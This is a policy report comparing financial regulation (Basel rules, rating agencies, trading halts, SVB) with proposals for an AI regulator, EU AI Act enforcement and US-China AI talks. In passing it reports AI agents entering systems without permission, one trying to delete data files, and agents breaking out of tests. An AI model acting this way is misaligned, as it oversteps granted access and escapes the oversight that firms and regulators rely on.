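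Banks also moved assets into off-balance-sheet vehicles, which were legally separate companies. A vehicle bought mortgages and other loans with money raised by selling short-term debt, which it had to replace every few weeks. Investors bought the debt because a bank promised to lend to the vehicle if it ran short. Basel I required no capital for a promise to lend that lasted less than a year, so banks made promises for 364 days and renewed them.

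By mid-2007, vehicles like these had more than $1.2 trillion of short-term debt outstanding, about twice as much as in early 2004. Investors stopped buying this debt in August, and the banks had to take the assets back or lend to the vehicles. The economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that the outside investors lost very little, so the banks had kept nearly all the risk while holding hardly any capital for it. The Basel Committee tightened its treatment of these vehicles in July 2009, almost two years after the market froze.

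### Ratings that the seller paid for

Banks could also use credit ratings to reduce the capital they had to hold. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a bond is to be repaid in full, with AAA as the top grade. American rules from 2001 assigned a 20% weight to mortgage securities with one of the two highest grades, compared with 50% for ordinary mortgages. A bank could therefore cut the capital it needed for $100 million of mortgages from $4 million to $1.6 million by exchanging them for highly rated securities made from similar loans.

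Regulators had in effect delegated part of the rule to private companies that could assess new products much faster than any government agency. But the issuer of a security chose and paid the rating company, and could go elsewhere if it expected a poor grade. The US commission that investigated the crisis found that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

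Poor models and a lack of data on falling house prices explain some of these errors, so the errors don't prove that the fees distorted the grades. Better evidence comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers, as Moody's already did. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that its grades rose to match Moody's after the switch. The rise was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality.

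Congress responded in 2010 by ordering regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, to study a system in which an independent body would assign the rating agency. The SEC never adopted such a system, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. The bill by Beyer and Jacobs would have the government assign AI testers, in an attempt to avoid the same conflict of interest.

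### Five weeks to stop a runaway share price

Regulators have been much faster when they already had the authority to act. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its previous close and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse, and a few shares briefly changed hands for a cent. The exchanges had introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but this fall did not meet the conditions for them.

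The SEC approved halts for individual stocks on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 index moved by 10% within five minutes, all exchanges would stop trading it for five minutes. Existing law let the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, draft the rules themselves, so the SEC only had to approve them. It approved them for a six-month trial, which limited the harm a mistake could do.

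The SEC later approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a moving band of prices. This design too had faults, and on 24 August 2015 it caused nearly 1,300 halts in one morning, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the halted shares. The exchanges revised their procedures again. Markets produce evidence about a trading rule every day, which makes this kind of correction fairly quick.

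A related reform took much longer. Later in May 2010, the SEC proposed a single database of all orders and trades. It would have helped the crash investigators, who needed until the end of September to publish a full account of that afternoon. Arguments over cost, design and privacy followed, and brokers did not begin reporting to the database until June 2020, long after regulators had gained the power to stop trading.

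### One weekend in March 2023

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, announced a large loss on its bonds. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they asked for another $100 billion on Friday. State regulators closed the bank that morning. On Sunday evening the federal government guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which New York regulators had just closed. The Federal Reserve also offered new loans to other banks so that they would not have to sell bonds at a loss.

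Officials could do this in a weekend because Congress had given them the powers decades earlier. Federal insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. A 1991 law allows a wider guarantee to protect the financial system if it has the support of two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. Congress's audit agency must then review the decision. The procedure was fast but had more checks than the export-control directive that took Fable 5 offline.

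Regulators had been much slower at prevention. The Fed's review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It also didn't have to meet the Basel requirement for 30 days of liquid assets, because American regulators had exempted most banks of its size in 2019. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the earlier American version of the requirement in December 2022, which might have forced it to act sooner. But even a bank that met a 30-day requirement could have struggled with a two-day run in which customers spread the alarm through group chats and social media and withdrew their money online.

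Protecting the uninsured depositors also cost the insurance fund about $16 billion, which it is recovering from other banks. Large depositors elsewhere may now expect the same protection.

A week later, Switzerland arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, a bank whose failure could have harmed other countries. The Financial Stability Board had published standards in 2011 for closing or restructuring such banks, and Swiss officials had a plan based on them. The plan was of limited use in the crisis because officials judged it too risky to carry out, and they issued an emergency decree instead. In 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a legal basis for cancelling about 16 billion francs of bonds as part of the rescue, and the regulator appealed.

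### The Financial Stability Board and AI

Banks' use of AI has recently tested how quickly the Board can respond. The Board studied the subject in 2017 and 2024. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) found that few national authorities had written separate rules for AI, probably because their existing requirements on governance, risk management and consumer protection covered the same themes. For example, a bank that must understand and control its risks must do so whichever model it uses. However, the paper suggested that regulators might need to add detail on matters such as models that nobody can explain and dependence on a few technology companies.

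On 10 June 2026 the Board published 12 draft practices for banks and other financial firms for six weeks of public comment. Bowman, who chairs the responsible committee, said members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The final version appeared on 15 October. Four of the practices cover firm-wide governance, and the other eight cover areas such as data, testing, human oversight and outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Board added material on AI agents after the consultation. The report includes the case of a life insurer whose agents tried to enter systems they had no permission to use when testers manipulated them, and one agent tried to delete data files.

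Four months from draft to final text is fast for an international body, but at the recent rate, AI time horizons double in slightly less time than that. The practices were easy to agree on because they are voluntary. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), repeats that the Board's decisions create no legal obligations. The practices may still matter, since Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence how supervisors judge firms.

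The Board thinks some of its practices would help with the newest danger, the effect of frontier AI on cyberattacks, though it did not write them for that purpose. In a letter of 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called this effect the most immediate concern. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey had warned that many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models. Bailey asked governments to make safe release a priority, while the Financial Stability Board (2026) was still "looking at what steps it can take". Its members regulate banks and markets, and few have any authority over AI developers.

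### Where finance kept pace

Financial regulators have kept pace best in emergencies that they can measure as they happen. Officials can see within minutes that share prices are plunging or depositors are withdrawing their money, and they can respond with reversible measures such as trading halts and emergency loans. Governments could give AI regulators similar powers in advance, but those regulators would often lack such a clear signal. They also could not recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas financial authorities can repay depositors after a bank fails.

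Broad duties to manage risk have lasted reasonably well as technology changed, though supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank were slow to enforce them. Detailed capital rules have fared worst. They took years to agree and longer to apply, and banks used the time to design products that fell just outside them. The Basel reforms have made large banks safer, and the Federal Reserve expects their capital to remain well above its pre-crisis level even after the planned cuts. But the reforms mostly corrected weaknesses exposed by the last crisis. Since then, much corporate lending has moved from banks to private credit funds, which the Basel capital standards do not cover directly. In his August letter, Bailey named private credit among the vulnerabilities that could spread a market fall across borders.

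## Could an AI regulator modelled on finance or aviation keep up?

Two of the AI leaders who proposed a regulator in 2026 modelled their proposals on American institutions that already supervise private firms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which helped draft the 2010 rules for trading halts in five weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft as safe to fly. Both want outside experts to test a frontier model before its release, but they disagree about who should be able to stop the release and how soon.

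### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit body that most brokerage firms dealing with the American public must join. FINRA (2025) says it writes rules for these firms, examines them, enforces its rules and federal securities law, registers brokers, and runs a forum for disputes with investors. Business Insider reports that it oversees more than 3,000 firms, which also fund it.

The SEC supervises this work. FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board approves it, but most rules also need the SEC's approval after public comment. By law, the SEC has 45 days from publishing a proposal to approve it, reject it or open a longer review, and it can extend the whole process to 240 days. FINRA filed a change to the rules on corporate financing on 22 January 2026, and the SEC was still considering it on 23 April (SEC, 2026). The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, according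 to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors, and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

FINRA mainly supervises how firms behave. It rarely approves new investment products before firms sell them, so testing every frontier model before release would be unfamiliar work for a body like FINRA.

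### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. The body would first choose benchmarks to define frontier models, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would qualify, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

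Developers would share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Its testers, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and check whether the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and replace any that had stopped being informative. It would write the tests in consultation with developers at first, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

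Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Much of this design is meant to save time. The body could itself change which models count as frontier, whereas only a legislature can change the compute thresholds in state law. Quarterly updates would roughly match the 3.6 months in which time horizons have recently doubled, and AI capabilities would not advance far during a 30-day review. The scheme would start as a voluntary one, so it would not have to wait for Congress. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry would pay for computing power and for scarce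 experts, who cost roughly $1 million a year each by Thomas's estimate.

American law may cancel part of the gain because a private body's rules can't take effect until a government agency approves them, as Thomas explains. If every new set of tests counted as a rule, and the agency took as long as the SEC is allowed to, the body would be writing its third set before the first came into force. Congress could avoid this by having the agency approve a general method and letting the body update the test questions under it. Letting the body change the scores that define a frontier model would be harder to justify, because those scores determine who must follow the rules. Thomas would have the government set the membership threshold, since established companies would gain from setting it in their own favour.

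Starting voluntarily also only postpones the slowest step, legislation, which compulsory testing would almost certainly need. Hassabis doesn't say when testing would become compulsory or who would judge whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*. The slowdown power raises another legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for safety.

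### Amodei's aviation-style agency

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules on 10 June, two days before the government forced his company to switch off Fable 5. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He had favoured transparency laws while the risks were still vague, because a stricter law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify stricter rules.

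Under his plan, every model above a compute threshold would undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four dangers and would have protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

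The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Private testing would follow the approach that Hadfield and Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In either case, the government would make the final decision. OpenAI's framework, published eight days earlier, would not let its evaluator block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

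| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Brokerage firms | Developers of models above benchmark thresholds | Developers of models above a compute threshold |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly AI companies | Not stated in his essay |
| Review before release | Hardly ever | Up to 30 days | Required, with no stated time limit |
| Power to stop a release | Not its usual role | Only after the voluntary phase | From the day the law takes effect |

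Aviation is a mixed precedent. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, which would be too slow for AI models. It can act much faster in an emergency. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second crash in five months, though China and the EU had acted sooner. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency for relying too heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the aircraft. A regulator under direct government control can therefore still depend on an industry that has most of the expertise.

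David Sacks called an AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China. Waiting times would depend mainly on how many models the law covered. If each review occupied one team for 30 days, two teams could review 15 models a year, although models that arrived together might still have to wait. Reviewing 100 models a year would take at least nine teams.

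### How the plan stalled in Washington

In April, Thomas had suggested a FINRA for AI in Lawfare, and Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper. Hassabis's essay then won praise from rivals, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Kahn reports that even Sacks thought its proposal better than direct government regulation.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, which was meant to satisfy financial firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies frustrated by June's improvised restrictions. Officials had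 not settled what the tests would involve, who would pay for them, or what the SEC would do.

In August the administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported on 28 August that progress had stalled.

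Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had raised objections when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official told Business Insider that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. But The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) says he did not ask Trump to scrap it, and instead argued that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach. The call came shortly before reports that the plan had stalled, but that doesn't prove it was the cause.

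Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports Zuckerberg as arguing that "even a month" could put the American lead over China at risk. A 30-day review would delay each release by up to a month, but developers could train the next model in the meantime, so the delays would not necessarily accumulate. At the recent rate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. That could matter in a very close race, but the delay is worth accepting if the review finds a serious danger.

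The proposal was still under consideration in early September. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted that industry would run the regulator under either model the administration was considering. The White House then turned to the voluntary accord of 29 September and to Jay Clayton's task force. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had "floated". Hassabis's standards body had not been created by early December.

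### A regulator without a law to enforce

FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation in finance, enforces laws that Congress passed. Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, therefore accepts a similar body as only one part of AI regulation in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us*. Steele also wants to avoid a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

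Congress took decades to build the legal basis for securities self-regulation. It created the SEC in 1934, allowed brokers to form supervised associations in 1938, and gave the SEC much stronger control over them in 1975. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, uses this history to warn that a neat division of work between private experts and a government supervisor may not last. An AI body set up by executive order would begin with no comparable law to enforce, only standards its members had helped write.

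The Constitution also limits what a private regulator can do quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC could review the decision. By similar reasoning, a private AI body might need a government official to confirm any decision to block a model, and an urgent block would then have to wait for that official. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) treats the Constitution as a reason to doubt the whole idea. The Cato Institute argues more narrowly that writing rules, auditing, and punishing violations raise different constitutional concerns, so Congress would have to decide which of these jobs a private body could do.

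Supporters largely concede that a statute is needed. Thomas wants it to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. It would also turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into a full supervising agency, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to assess cyber or biological threats. Until then, he argues, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that met the agreement's standards. This arrangement could start soon, but developers that didn't need government contracts could stay out.

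### FINRA's record on policing and speed

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, doubts that FINRA is worth copying. Targeted News Service carried the group's analysis by Evan LeFlore and Benjamin Schiffrin in October 2026. As Ramzanali and Lenhart quote it, the group found "little evidence" that FINRA had policed brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing, and expected an AI version without the backing of such an agency to be weaker.

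FINRA's treatment of brokers with long disciplinary records supports some of this criticism. In 2018 Better Markets called FINRA's proposals for supervising them too weak (InvestmentNews, *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers*, 2018). FINRA later gained the power to label a risky firm "restricted". Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA gave no firm the label in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. Government supervision has failed too, as when the SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings.

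The same rule shows that self-regulation is not always fast. FINRA published its proposal for restricted firms in May 2019, and the rule took effect 32 months later, in January 2022. Self-regulation of the electricity grid, which Thomas cites as another precedent, has also been slow. In July 2016 the federal energy regulator ordered the grid's self-regulatory organisation to write a standard on cybersecurity risks from suppliers, which took effect in October 2020. These times are similar to the two to four years a controversial federal rule usually takes. In 2010 the exchanges needed only five weeks to introduce trading halts, but they wanted to restore confidence as much as the SEC did.

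Thomas expects insiders to write better rules sooner because they know the technology, but recognises that they might write one set to satisfy the law and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the private body failed to respond adequately. This would give AI companies a reason to act, provided the agency had enough experts to make the threat believable.

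### Does industry money buy speed?

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise the question of money in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare a body that depends on the companies it tests to the credit-rating agencies of 2008. They also identify four other problems:

- **National security:** some test results would themselves be valuable secrets, and a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies.
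- **Legitimacy:** allies may not accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards, and the public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent:** companies currently decide, one release at a time, what outsiders may examine, and they employ many of the people able to do the testing.
- **Measurement:** no settled science of testing exists, and a certificate can become misleading if the system changes afterwards.

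They see these as design problems, not reasons to delay. Their first remedy is to separate the body's functions and their funding. Money from neutral sources would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment.

Thomas relies more on the board. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so Thomas thinks a private board whose members only the board can remove would be better protected from politics.

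FINRA's plans weaken this argument. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public majority stems from a 1996 case in which the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market, partly because the dealers it supervised had too much influence over it. FINRA replies that this conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff control enforcement decisions. The SEC has not yet decided. If an AI law relied on an independent majority, Congress would have to put that majority in the statute so that the body couldn't later ask to remove it.

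AI companies would also have more financial power over their regulator than brokers have over FINRA. If five developers shared the costs equally, any of them could withdraw a fifth of the budget during the voluntary phase. Thomas would replace their contributions with a compulsory charge on companies that supply computing power. This would help, but Google would still be a major payer because it supplies computing power as well as developing frontier models.

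Drug regulation provides better evidence on how industry funding affects a regulator. Since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which agreed to review applications by set deadlines. Congress's audit agency found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, although agency officials disputed their data. A 30-day limit could put AI testers under similar pressure to pass a model before they had finished testing it.

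The drug fees went to a government agency, so industry can fund a regulator without governing it. Thomas doubts that Congress would give an AI agency enough freedom over pay and hiring. Congress has given some of that freedom to the federal agency that supervises national banks, which is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though it pays nothing like $1 million a year. A compulsory fee could therefore pay for much of the testing speed that Hassabis wants without giving companies seats on the board, but it would not make Congress pass the necessary law any sooner. The greater threat to independence is letting the companies choose their testers, vote on the standards or withdraw their money, and Hassabis's voluntary phase has no clear protection against companies withdrawing their money.

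## Can AI rules hold across borders?

Hassabis's standards body would eventually test any model offered in the United States, wherever its developer is based. The EU already claims similar authority over foreign companies. Rules can also apply across borders if a club of countries admits only products from places it has certified, or if governments directly agree on common rules.

### The EU's power over foreign developers

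The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office in Europe. Most companies without an office there must appoint a representative in the EU to whom officials can send demands. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Detailed procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

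The first cases concern the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

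OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, so a formal investigation would start at least five months later. At the recent rate, AI time horizons grow about 2.6-fold in five months. The American export-control directive against Anthropic took three days. The EU's procedure is slower, but it lets companies see the case file and respond to preliminary findings.

The Commission and some lawyers also disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes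 enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run. This argument is strongest for a model that the company sells in Europe or is preparing to sell there. It is much weaker for a research model kept inside the company, even though such a model could do just as much damage if it escaped.

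Politics may also limit enforcement. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration could treat action against American developers as an attack on US commercial interests. The Commission's strongest sanction is to exclude a company from the EU market, which matters only if the company wants to sell there.

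### Is there a Brussels effect in AI?

EU rules often spread beyond Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Other countries may copy an EU statute, or companies may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected parts of the proposed AI Act to spread in both ways.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency, but its fines reach only about €21,000 and it requires no outside audit. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it already follows most EU market rules. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist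 governance, in which authorities try their own approaches to shared goals and learn from the results.

The most detailed check is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own but are influential as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

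There is better evidence that companies are changing their practices. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will have future Claude models put a hidden watermark in the text they write, to comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers have also signed the EU's code of practice. A Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, reported in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), provides weaker evidence. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. The widely quoted finding that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU therefore describes fewer than 100 companies, or about 3% of the sample. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and have to comply anyway.

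How far the effect goes will depend on whether a company can comply in Europe alone. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that AI compliance is easier to split by market than compliance with the EU's privacy law. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for that law and saw no reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers. The opposing argument is that the code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

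Each argument is plausible for some duties. A company can easily publish a summary of its training data in only one region, whereas training a model to refuse to help with bioweapons will usually protect people everywhere. EU rules are therefore most likely to spread when they concern how developers build and secure a model, though these rules are also the most exposed to the dispute about research.

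### Certifying countries instead of companies

A club could give countries a stronger reason to adopt similar laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect companies.

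Members would use trade to put pressure on countries that failed certification. As summarised in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop selling advanced chips and other inputs to those places. A country could join without giving foreign inspectors access to its companies' models, which should make the plan easier to accept than an AI version of the IAEA. National regulators could also update their tests without waiting for every other member.

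GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the UN bodies for aviation and shipping as models. Existing certification schemes show that pressure on countries that fall short of standards can work, but slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new routes to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had improved its oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of governments not established by treaty, blacklisted 23 jurisdictions over money laundering in 2000 and 2001 and removed the last one in October 2006.

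Customs officers can see where an aircraft or a ship comes from, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Members would probably have to rely on companies' own declarations, or restrict the ban to AI services and a few sensitive products. Border checks also wouldn't catch an open-weight model that anyone can download.

Setting the standard would be difficult too. If certification required a law obliging developers to have their models evaluated, only the EU would qualify among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined. The United States has no such federal law. A club that excluded the United States would have to block most of the best models, which its members are unlikely to accept, but a standard low enough for every country to meet would change very little.

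Later proposals have moved towards American leadership. Altman's forum would certify countries and companies in return for access to frontier models. Under Hassabis's plan, foreign developers would face the same test as American ones, and no other government would have to join. One large market can set up such a system more quickly, but other countries would have little say in it. None of these clubs exists yet.

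### The United States and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York before a visit by President Xi. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok thought cooperation most likely on cybersecurity and crisis communication, where both countries are vulnerable.

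Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Xi's visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

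The announced commitment does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or penalize a failure to report. Either side could therefore decide that an escaped AI agent was a private company's problem and say nothing. By contrast, reporting under the Early Notification Convention, which covers nuclear accidents, is a legal duty.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House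 included this in its written account. An unwritten promise is harder to rely on because officials on the two sides may remember it differently.

The dialogue was at least arranged quickly, about two months after the first break-ins became public, and it includes the two governments that matter most. But channels between them have failed when needed. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. A channel that technical staff used every month for minor incidents would be more likely to work in a serious one.

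### The UN, the summits and the testing institutes

The wider international bodies include many more countries, but none can force a developer or a government to do anything.

| Body | Began | Who takes part | What participants have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first, more than 80 countries by 2026 | Non-binding declarations and voluntary company pledges |
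| Network of government AI institutes | November 2024 | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain and the EU, but not China | Joint testing exercises and shared methods |
| UN scientific panel | Created August 2025 | 40 experts | Reports that do not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | 170 countries at the first meeting | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary |

Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up the UN panel and dialogue. The General Assembly created them 11 months later and approved the panel's members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. A preliminary report came 22 months after the first agreement.

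The panel and the dialogue also have no formal connection, a gap criticized by two people who led the dialogue's work on safety: Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they ask for a channel from the scientists to the negotiators before the next meeting in May 2027. They also want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing standards and create a fund that would let poorer countries take part. These proposals are sensible, but even a better-informed dialogue would have no power to issue rules.

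The summits have been more productive, mostly because of what companies and legislators did afterwards. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China endorsed a statement on the dangers of frontier AI. That summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The promise was voluntary, but by January 2026 California law required the largest developers to do much the same.

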